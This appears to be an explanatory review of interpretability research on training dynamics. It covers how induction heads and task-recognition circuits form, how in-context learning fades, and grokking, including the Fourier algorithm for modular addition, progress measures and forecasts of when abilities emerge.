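|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | about 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | about 2,800 | 46 million |
| 64 | 1,024 | about 1,700 | 110 million |

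With larger batches and longer contexts, induction heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, which is a very good fit, but the runs ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Over such a wide range, the correlation can be high even if individual predictions are noticeably off. The rule also comes from ordinary text, and no batch size or context length would produce induction heads if copying didn't help the model predict the data.

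Repetition affected whether induction heads formed and how strong they became, but had no significant effect on when they appeared. To study this further, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the pair statistics of real English and controlled two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens A that have already appeared in the text with some B after them. Reliability is how often the same B follows again. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly this value:

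reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 10 percent, the boundary for induction heads to form is about 37 percent reliability. At a frequency of 1 percent, it is about 89 percent. Reliability matters more than the number of repeats. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10 percent and a reliability of 90 percent, but not with a frequency of 90 percent and a reliability of 10 percent, although 9 percent of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. Close to the boundary, whether induction heads formed could depend on having Zipf-distributed tokens that fell into categories, which agrees with part of what Chan and colleagues found.

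The effect of context size seems to contradict *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, where doubling the context quadrupled the training time, but the tasks differ. Longer contexts make the right token harder to find, and this is the main effect in a task with one answer per sequence. In language modelling, they also provide more predictions per update and more repeated pairs, which Aoyama and colleagues think outweigh the difficulty.

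Researchers can also give a model the circuit in advance. *What Survives the Reset* examines 127-million-parameter models that were trained on some natural language before their main training run. After 10 million words of the main run, their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 45 percent lower than that of models that started from random weights. Transplanting only the induction circuit into a randomly initialized model gave about 80 percent of the benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, the advantage from the full early training had shrunk to 1 percent, presumably because the other models had learned much the same thing from the data.

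### Recognising a source or counting from scratch

A model that memorises its training data can still use the context. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains with ten states each. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced this kind of task and concluded that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms rather than a single ability.

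In this task, a network can predict the next state by counting what has followed the current state so far, which works for any chain. It can also identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities. The second method needs less context, because a network that has identified the chain can predict accurately even after a state that has appeared only once in the sequence. But it may fail on unfamiliar chains.

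All the networks first learned to predict from the frequencies of single states. What they learned next depended on K:

| Number of training chains | Next stage |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recognition of the training chains, without an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head, which later gives way to recognition |
| More than about 7,000 | An induction head, with no later switch to recognition |

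The induction head is the statistical kind that Edelman and colleagues described. Gibson and colleagues call the other circuit a task recognition head. Its first attention layer combines each state with the previous one, and the first MLP layer turns the pair into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence to produce a task vector. The last MLP layer combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next state.

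The first MLP layer must be nonlinear for this to work. If it were linear, each pair's vector would be the sum of one vector for each letter, and the long sequences ABABAB... and AABBAABB... would have the same average pair vector because both are half A's and half B's. A nonlinear layer can give AB a vector that isn't such a sum, so the average also reflects which letters follow which.

To check this account, Gibson and colleagues transferred the second attention layer's output from a sequence generated by one chain to a sequence generated by another, and the network then predicted according to the first chain. This resembles work on task vectors and function vectors in language models, where transferring one vector also changed the task the model performed. Gibson and colleagues could trace the whole circuit that builds and reads the vector, although only in a small network.

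#### Why induction heads start to form

The team also asked why networks leave the single-state stage, since previous-state attention and matching are useful mainly in combination. Two weak correlations favour their growth individually. Random chains are slightly more likely to return to the state they were in two steps earlier, which favours attention to the previous state. With ten states, the average probability of this is about 10.8 percent instead of 10 percent. The current state is also slightly over-represented in the averages that the first layer writes at positions that often follow it, which favours matching.

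When the team removed the two-step correlation by replacing the second-to-last state, previous-state attention grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as their theory predicts. The theory also implies that training time grows more slowly than context length if the network learns from every position. Doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 states should make training take about 1.6 times as long, compared with four times as long in the earlier task. This holds for plain gradient descent with a simple form of position encoding, but not for more sophisticated training methods.

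#### Two thresholds with different causes

The threshold at 94 chains arises because recognition and the induction head compete during training. If the output is a weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions and recognition has 80 percent of the weight, the induction head receives only a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get. A circuit with a small early lead can therefore win even if the other would eventually predict better. In 64 runs with exactly 94 chains, the induction head formed fairly early or not at all.

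Gibson and colleagues then changed how fast the circuits learned. Slowing the growth of previous-state attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last MLP layer the identity of the chain, which made memorising faster, raised it tenfold. This is strong evidence for a race between the circuits, because if the threshold depended only on how much the network can store, slowing one circuit's learning should not change it.

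The threshold at 7,000 seems to come from limited capacity instead. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, removing one layer from the final MLP lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding one to the first MLP hardly changed it. A larger task vector raised the threshold. The 7,000 is an estimate, because the switch to recognition takes longer and longer as K approaches the threshold. Extrapolating the share of memorised chains gives a threshold of about 5,000.

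These results help settle an earlier disagreement. Some researchers had suggested that networks generalise when they can no longer memorise everything, while Nguyen and Nallamala (2025) emphasised learning speed in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Both explanations can be right, at different levels of data diversity. The recognition circuit can also generalise. With enough training chains and a large enough task vector, it predicted new chains about as well as counting does, without an induction head. So in-context generalisation alone doesn't prove that a network has an induction head.

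### When in-context learning fades

Between the two thresholds, induction heads form and are later replaced. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had found similar fading in the handwriting task. They trained for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as Chan and colleagues. Every sequence was bursty, so copying could always give the right answer. Even so, in-context accuracy slowly declined after its initial rise, while the training loss kept falling and in-weights learning improved.

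In-context learning was no more stable in deeper models. Training on more characters made its decline gentler, and a Zipf exponent of 1 delayed it. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline for as long as the team trained, but in-weights learning then faded instead. The usual loss of in-context learning is roughly the reverse of grokking, where a general solution replaces a memorised one. The team suspected that memorising eventually replaces copying because softmax always leaves some attention on the wrong tokens, so copying is never perfectly precise.

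In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied how in-context learning appears and fades in two-layer attention-only transformers. The network's final strategy was a hybrid. It memorised which label belongs to each character, but could use this knowledge only if the label appeared in the context. For example, a network that had memorised 3 as the label for "comb" would answer 3 after "kite 3, drum 8, comb", even though the context contained no earlier comb. If 3 were missing from the context, the network would do little better than guess.

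The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch. Early on, the first layer had previous-token heads. Later, each token attended to itself in these heads, and the second layer selected labels by their identity rather than by the token before them. When the team inserted the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the network still went from copying to the hybrid strategy. On an ordinary sequence, either mechanism can therefore produce the same attention to the correct label.

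Sharing the second layer also helps copying develop. On data that only copying could solve, networks trained from scratch learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a network that had ended up with the hybrid. Weights from the middle of training also worked when they came from a network that had never been able to use copying, but copying no longer emerged once the hybrid had fully formed.

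The team captured this mixture of cooperation and competition in a toy model. With single numbers in place of its vectors, the loss is:

((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

Copying and the hybrid both need b and c, which stand for the shared second layer, but copying also needs a and the hybrid also needs d. The last term penalises having both a and d. In the full model, d is a longer vector and takes longer to learn, so copying comes first. But even when abc = 1, a loss of μ(1 − dbc)² remains, so d keeps growing and eventually makes a fall back to zero. If μ is zero, this remaining loss is zero too, and copying lasts.

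The toy model gave Singh and colleagues the idea of making copying easier. In the original data, the earlier image and the final one showed the same character in different handwriting. When they used the identical image both times, in-context learning no longer faded in either the small transformer or a 12-layer one. This result is the best support for their explanation because they drew the idea from the toy model before testing it.

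### Whether language models lose it too

A narrow form of fading does occur in ordinary language models. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested whether BERT models could infer a word's part of speech from its place in a sentence. People can do this with invented words, as in "the gluck is wug". The team replaced the noun and adjective in such sentences with random vectors and trained a simple classifier to read the part of speech from the model's internal activations. Accuracy rose early in training and then dropped to chance. They saw similar fading in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

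For real words, the benefit of context over the word's own embedding also shrank, but more slowly, especially for rare words. The embeddings themselves came to contain more information about parts of speech, so the smaller benefit doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse at using context. In a small artificial version of the task, Anand and colleagues preserved the ability to handle unseen tokens by repeatedly resetting the embeddings, which kept the model from relying on memorised words.

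None of this work shows that language models lose few-shot learning or induction as a whole. In the Anthropic study, the in-context learning score stayed roughly constant after the phase change, and induction heads are still present in fully trained models. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models in 2023, but they suggested that the many rare words in natural text might explain why nobody had documented fading in those models. Their results suggest that rare words would only delay fading, so it could still occur with much longer training.

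## Grokking and the algorithm found inside a grokked network

In grokking, unlike in the experiments on fading, memorised answers come first and a general method replaces them much later.

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI named and described the effect in *Grokking* (2022). Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that the team found it by accident when they trained a small network for much longer than usual. Each of their networks trained on some entries in the table of an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and had to fill in the rest. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. Every number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

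In the best-known example, a network trained on half of a division table got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks on an operation that combines permutations. They found that when the training data covered about 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point made generalisation take 40 to 50 percent longer, so removing five would make it take roughly five to eight times as long. Weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most other changes to training. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never generalised in the time available, even with 95 percent of the table.

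The team also plotted the output weights for each number. For modular addition, a line joining each number to the one 8 higher traced a circle. They thought such pictures might one day help people understand unfamiliar mathematical objects, but they did not work out how the network used the circle.

### Double descent and the induction-head phase change

Grokking resembles double descent, in which a model's error on unseen data gets worse and then improves again as the model gets larger, has more data or trains for longer. In the division example, the loss on unseen entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, which Power and colleagues described as double descent. Neel Nanda, who later led the main analysis of grokking, was less convinced that the two are the same. In double descent over training time, the test loss falls, rises and falls again, but in grokking it rises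 from the level of random guessing without falling first. Double descent over model size or data also involves comparing many trained networks, whereas grokking happens within one training run.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes grokking as the closest known parallel to its own phase change, because both happen during training. But its models never saw the same training data twice, so they had no fixed set of examples to memorise. Their phase change is visible in the training loss, whereas a network's training loss is already close to zero when it groks.

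Nanda had worked on both of Anthropic's induction-head papers, and Tom Lieberum had written one of the replications. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), they linked induction heads and grokking with an experiment. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers to predict the repeated tokens in random sequences where one stretch appeared twice, a task that requires induction. When the network saw new sequences at every step, the training and test losses dropped abruptly and together. With only 512 sequences and weight decay, it memorised the sequences first, and the test loss dropped much later.

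The same thing happened with five-digit addition. A network trained on 700 examples grokked, but one trained on new pairs of numbers did not, since there are 10 billion possible pairs and it almost never saw one twice. Nanda and Lieberum concluded that grokking is what a phase change looks like when data are limited and regularisation, such as weight decay, slightly favours the general solution over the memorised one. In the published work, the evidence from the repetition and five-digit tasks consists of loss curves, not a full circuit analysis. Still, it is a good test of the link, since the only major change was the amount of data.

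This doesn't mean that large language models grok in the same way. In a later review of the work, Nanda called grokking a "fragile" state that needs many passes over the same data and just the right settings, and said people often overrate it as a clue to how language models learn. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the similar criticism that grokking mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets. These datasets are still useful for interpretability because the network is small and the task has an exact answer.

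### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this to reverse engineer a grokked network. Three of the five researchers, including Nanda and Lieberum, were independent, and the other two worked at the University of California, Berkeley.

Their network takes "a b =" as input and has to output a + b modulo 113. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, followed by an MLP layer with 512 neurons. The team trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single update on all the training pairs. The team set weight decay to 1, which at their learning rate shrinks every weight by 0.1 percent per update.

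The network soon got every training pair right but still did poorly on the held-out pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

### Adding numbers with waves

The algorithm places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, counting from 0 to 112 and back to 0 goes around the circle once, and if k is 14, it goes around 14 times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around at 113 automatically because a full turn leads back to the same point.

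The network stores each point as its cosine and sine. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers then combine them using two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

(The paper has a typing error in the first of these, with cos(wa)cos(wa) in place of cos(wa)cos(wb).) Finally, the output weights calculate a logit for every possible answer c:

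cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its weights. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. With frequency 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The identities give 0.62 and 0.78 for their sum, which is the point that belongs to 1. The logits are then:

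| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38, because its neighbours on the circle score almost as well. With both frequencies, it leads by 1.60, because both waves are highest at the right answer but have their next-highest values at different wrong answers. The network could also widen the lead by making one wave larger, but weight decay penalises large weights. Two waves at half the height would still give a lead of 0.80, more than twice the lead from one full-sized wave.

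This matters more with 113 possible answers. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If the network adds five waves of equal height with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

#### How neurons multiply

The identities require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but an MLP neuron receives only a weighted sum of its inputs. The nonlinear function it applies to this sum can supply the product. If that function squared its input, cos(wa) + cos(wb) would become cos²(wa) + 2cos(wa)cos(wb) + cos²(wb), whose middle term contains the product. The network's neurons instead use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a partly similar effect.

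In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the terms that the network doesn't need. They trained a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, to add modulo 23. After training, they replaced its ReLU function with squaring, and it still got every answer right. With cubing, it got only 3.6 percent right. The trained network depends on the part of ReLU that gives the same output for an input and its negative, and cubing has no such part.

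Each neuron in this network used a single frequency. Its output contained the wanted wave, cos(w(a + b − c)), plus two unwanted waves that depended on the neuron's phase (how far its wave was shifted). The phases were spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves largely cancelled when the network added up the neurons' outputs. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

The cancellation is incomplete even in theory. They proved that an idealised network with squaring neurons and all possible frequencies also raises the logits of 2a and 2b, by half as much as that of the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the logits are, up to a common factor, 2.5 for the right answer, 1, 0.75 for the false peaks at 6 and 3, and −1 for the other numbers. The right answer still has the highest logit, and larger weights can make its lead as large as necessary.

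This describes the finished network but doesn't explain why training finds waves. He et al. found that several frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner usually starts out strong, with phases in the input and output weights that already fit together well, so the outcome depends on the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) criticizes earlier theories for assuming that waves were the right way to describe the weights, and tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data instead.

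### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

A network could have wave-like weights without using them this way, so Nanda and colleagues checked each step of the algorithm in their network.

The team began with the embeddings. The Fourier transform can write any table of 113 numbers as a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 56, plus a constant. A table of random numbers would need all of these frequencies. The embedding matrix contained only six to any significant degree, and later parts of the network used only five, which the team calls the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

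They then looked at the weights that turn the neurons' outputs into logits. These weights read almost entirely from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. If the network uses this algorithm, the neurons' activity along these directions should follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these functions explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in that activity. Together, five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95 percent of the variation in the more than 1.4 million logits across all pairs and answers.

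Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the neuron's activity. For example, the output weights of the 44 neurons at frequency 14 consisted almost entirely of waves of that frequency.

A good fit is still only a correlation, so the team changed the network and measured its loss again:

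| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the logits were slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten directions raised the loss above 4.73, the level for random guessing. Removing any one key frequency also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

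This is much stronger evidence than researchers had for the induction circuit, where the standard account recovered only 35 percent of the loss difference in Redwood's strictest test. Although the two tests differ, the comparison gives a sense of how unusually complete this analysis is. Even so, 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency well, and Nanda later acknowledged that some details of the model remained unexplained.

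The team repeated the analysis on four networks with different random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies, but the frequencies varied between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that later work called this algorithm the "clock" and found that other training settings can lead to a different one, called the "pizza".

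### Attention patterns that look like waves

The attention heads in this network show how little an attention pattern may reveal by itself. At the "=" sign, each head divides nearly all of its attention between a and b, with less than half a percent on average going to the "=" sign itself. The split between a and b changes with the numbers in a way that seems arbitrary, although a head that helps with addition might be expected to attend equally to both numbers or always to the same one.

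Nanda and colleagues found that the attention weight on a closely follows this formula:

weight on a = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Here α and β are constants for each head. One head has frequency 35, α = −0.26 and β = −0.14. When b is 0, the formula gives this head a weight on a of about 0.95 if a is 12, 0.48 if a is 13 and 0.77 if a is 14. Someone would have little chance of guessing the rule from these three weights, and saying that the head "attends to 12 more than to 13" would be true but useless. Plotting the weights for all pairs reveals regular stripes, but the plot doesn't show what the stripes are for.

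The formula explains 98 to 99 percent of the variation in each head's weights. It works because each head gives every number a fixed attention score that follows a wave of one frequency. Each head has only two positions to choose from, so softmax depends on the difference between their scores. Softmax was so close to linear here that replacing it with a linear function slightly lowered the loss.

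Two of the heads use their attention weights to carry out part of the algorithm's calculation. In each, the attention weight and the information it multiplies both contain waves of the same frequency, so the result includes some of the products that the addition identities require.

The other two heads both have frequency 42, but their attention patterns are opposite. When one puts 80 percent of its attention on a, the other puts about 20 percent there. Both write almost the same information, so together they always move the equivalent of one full copy of a and one of b. The variation in attention cancels out, so the pair strengthens the key frequencies in the residual stream. The team suspected that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that the network uses these heads to compensate. Examining one head at a time would miss this function.

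### Measuring the circuit before the jump

Once the team knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They wanted progress measures that change smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and are causally tied to it. They based two of these measures on the ablations.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits contain only the key-frequency waves that depend on a + b, plus a constant. It measures how well the network could do with the general algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only these waves are removed from the logits. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should affect them little. If excluded loss rises while training loss stays low, the network must be relying more on the general algorithm, even for pairs it had already memorised.

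Using these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During memorisation, the network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it gradually shifts to the general algorithm, although this shift is not visible in the training or test loss. The total size of the weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay drives the shift. During cleanup, the weights shrink faster and the memorised parts disappear.

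Surprisingly, the test loss drops during cleanup, when the general algorithm is already in place. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose that for some unseen pair, the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 5 over a certain wrong answer, but leftovers from memorisation add 8 to the wrong one. The wrong answer is then ahead by 3, and the loss is about 3.05. If the circuit's lead grows to 8 and the leftovers shrink to 2, the right answer is ahead by 6 and the loss is about 0.002. The team's results support this explanation, since keeping only the key frequencies improved accuracy on the task before the full network had grokked.

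### Whether grokking is gradual underneath

Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking comes from the gradual growth of a general mechanism and the later removal of memorised parts, rather than from a sudden shift. The excluded loss rose steadily for thousands of epochs before the jump, which would not happen if the network wandered randomly until it stumbled on a general solution. The strength of each of the five waves in the logits also grew smoothly. The other four networks went through the same phases. All four had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

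The measures are biased because the team chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network, so restricted loss had to be low by the end of training. The timing is still informative, because restricted loss began to fall long before the test loss did. The team also described a version of excluded loss that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. It removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest loss. This version gave broadly similar results, but it still requires knowing that the network uses waves.

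The gradual changes were also uneven. The curve for restricted loss bends when grokking begins, and the weights become much more concentrated in a few frequencies during cleanup. The "sudden" drop in test loss, on the other hand, falls within a phase of 4,600 epochs, more than half as long as circuit formation. It looks abrupt partly because test loss changes so little beforehand.

The choice of metric can exaggerate the jump further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a score with a threshold can jump even if the quantity behind it changes smoothly. Accuracy has such a threshold, since a prediction counts as wrong until the correct answer has the highest logit. This can't fully explain grokking, though, because test loss has no such threshold and also drops sharply.

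The phases may depend on the setup. The network trained by He and colleagues, on 75 percent of all pairs with a weight decay of 2, also went through three stages, but these were memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first generalisation stage, the test loss drops sharply while the total size of the weights is still growing and weight decay is already removing the weaker frequencies from each neuron. In the second, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings the test accuracy close to 100 percent. Both accounts include memorisation and a gradual removal of unneeded parts, but they differ on whether the weights must shrink before the network generalises.

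Other researchers argue that grokking is a real phase transition. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) attributes it to interactions among many neurons that measures of neuron pairs cannot capture. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a test from physics, which checks whether the change becomes sharper as the system grows, as a true phase transition does. They trained networks on modular addition with many moduli and shares of training data, using 50 random starts for each combination. They then measured how concentrated each final network's internal representations were in a few directions.

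As the modulus grew, this concentration depended more sharply on the share of training data, with a common boundary at roughly 40 percent. The variation between random starts peaked near that boundary, and the peak kept growing without levelling off. Bi and colleagues concluded that the data were strong evidence against a smooth change, but they could not determine the type of transition.

Bi and colleagues compared the final states of networks trained on different amounts of data, much as Lavie and colleagues did for the previous-token head. Nanda and colleagues followed individual networks over time, so the results from Bi and colleagues contradict theirs less directly than they may seem to. A small change in the amount of data could decide whether a network ends up with the general solution, even if every network that gets there builds it gradually.

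### Predicting when the jump will come

Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, even though the circuit grows for thousands of epochs before it. They had no theory of how far the circuit must develop before the test loss falls. They also derived their progress measures from a finished network and then applied them to earlier checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the usual procedure. This procedure can explain a change after it happens, but a warning system would need the measure before the ability exists.

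Researchers have looked for measures that require less knowledge of the circuit. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studies operations for which no exact algorithm is known. It measures how strongly a few frequencies dominate the weights and whether the waves are mostly sines or mostly cosines. The first measure works well for addition and the second for multiplication, so researchers still have to find out which one suits the task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses no information about the circuit. It cites earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which the curvature of the loss in certain directions increased sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised.

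A warning sign of grokking is useful only if it rarely appears when grokking is not about to happen. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested warning signs on 466 grokking runs with modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. One method gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 percent of the grokking delay, on new runs of the kind it was fitted to. When Howe changed the training so that the size of the weights no longer indicated progress, the warning time fell to zero. Thresholds fitted to one task did not work on the other. A method that needed no labels looked excellent at first but failed a test Howe specified in advance.

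Forecasts worked better for induction heads, where the previous-token head is a known precursor. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. When a previous-token head formed predicted the order in which the runs developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, because it detected the change as it was happening.

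Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between the warning sign and the emergence of induction. But across 80 runs with various settings, the sign usually appeared about 84 percent of the way to that emergence. If it appears at step 5,000, for example, induction should emerge at around step 5,950.

Howe also designed an artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself. Previous-token heads then formed even in ten networks that could not develop induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in every one. When the rule also required early signs of copying, the false alarms disappeared, and the median warning was 1,900 steps in networks that did develop induction.

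## Why generalisation comes late in grokking

The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues show that the general circuit grows for thousands of steps before the test loss drops. They don't explain why the circuit comes so late, or why a network builds it at all when it already gets every training example right. The main explanations involve the size of the weights, features the network is slow to change, and rounding errors.

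### General circuits need smaller weights

A network that has memorised its training data can still lower its loss by raising the logits of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. They argue that grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network therefore memorises first, and weight decay gradually shifts it to the generalising circuit.

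Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of data. A general circuit handles new examples unchanged, but memorising another example takes more weight. Suppose each memorised example needs 0.02 units of squared weight and the general circuit needs 30 units. Memorising then needs less than the general circuit with 1,000 examples (20 units), the same with 1,500, and more with 3,000 (60 units). Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

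They tested the idea on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. To get networks that could only memorise, they trained on random answers. To get networks that used only the general circuit, they trained on a lot of data and checked that over 95 percent of the logits' size came from the waves used by the Fourier algorithm. As the amount of training data increased, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, but the general ones did not.

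The theory also predicts that a grokked network should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising becomes the more efficient solution again. Nobody had reported this effect, so Varma and colleagues tested for it by training networks on all the pairs and then continuing with only a subset. The networks still got the subset right, but when it was small enough, their accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100 percent to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking.

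Ordinary forgetting usually happens when a network trains on new material, but here the team had only removed examples. The threshold also stayed almost the same when they changed the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more without changing which one is penalised less. I find this the best evidence for the theory, since the prediction could easily have failed.

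Near the critical size, the two circuits might also end up equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, and at least six clearly settled at partial accuracy after a delay. This is weaker support for the theory, because it allowed such "semi-grokking" but did not require it.

The critical size also depends on a network's starting weights. Networks reached about 70 percent accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs when they started from random weights, but with only 800 to 1,000 when they started from a grokked network. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept oversimplified. They also assume that the general circuit is slower to learn without explaining why, and their theory relies on weight decay, although some networks grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent may also tend towards efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does.

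### Features that change late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, with features that don't suit the task, and learns better features later. In lazy training, the weights change so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of the changes. The network combines the random features it started with and hardly alters them. In rich training, it learns new features. In their account, grokking requires enough data for the network to find the better features, but not so much that it needs them to fit the training examples.

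Multiplying a network's output by a larger number α makes its training lazier, meaning that the network behaves more like a linear model of its weights. Take a network with one weight w that starts at 1, an output of α(w² − 1) and a target of 1. If α is 1, the weight has to grow to 1.41, which changes the slope of w² by 41 percent. If α is 100, the weight only has to grow to 1.005 and the slope changes by 0.5 percent, so the output is almost linear in w over that range.

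Most of the analysis uses a task where the target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The network first moved toward a linear fit to the data, which made the test loss rise. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights began to line up with the hidden direction and the test loss fell. A larger α made the delay longer, and a small enough α removed it. For inputs with D entries, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples for this task, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. With 100 entries, grokking would be possible somewhere between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

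The same control worked on the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where setting α to 0.15 almost eliminated the delay. This is good causal evidence that laziness affects the delay, including outside the simple task for which Kumar and colleagues developed the theory.

Kumar and colleagues also present a counterexample to explanations based on shrinking weights. A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 grokked without weight decay, and its weights grew. Earlier researchers had linked grokking to large initial weights, but they attribute this link to lazy training, which large initial weights also cause. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models, accordingly treats grokking as an avoidable result of poor initialisation.

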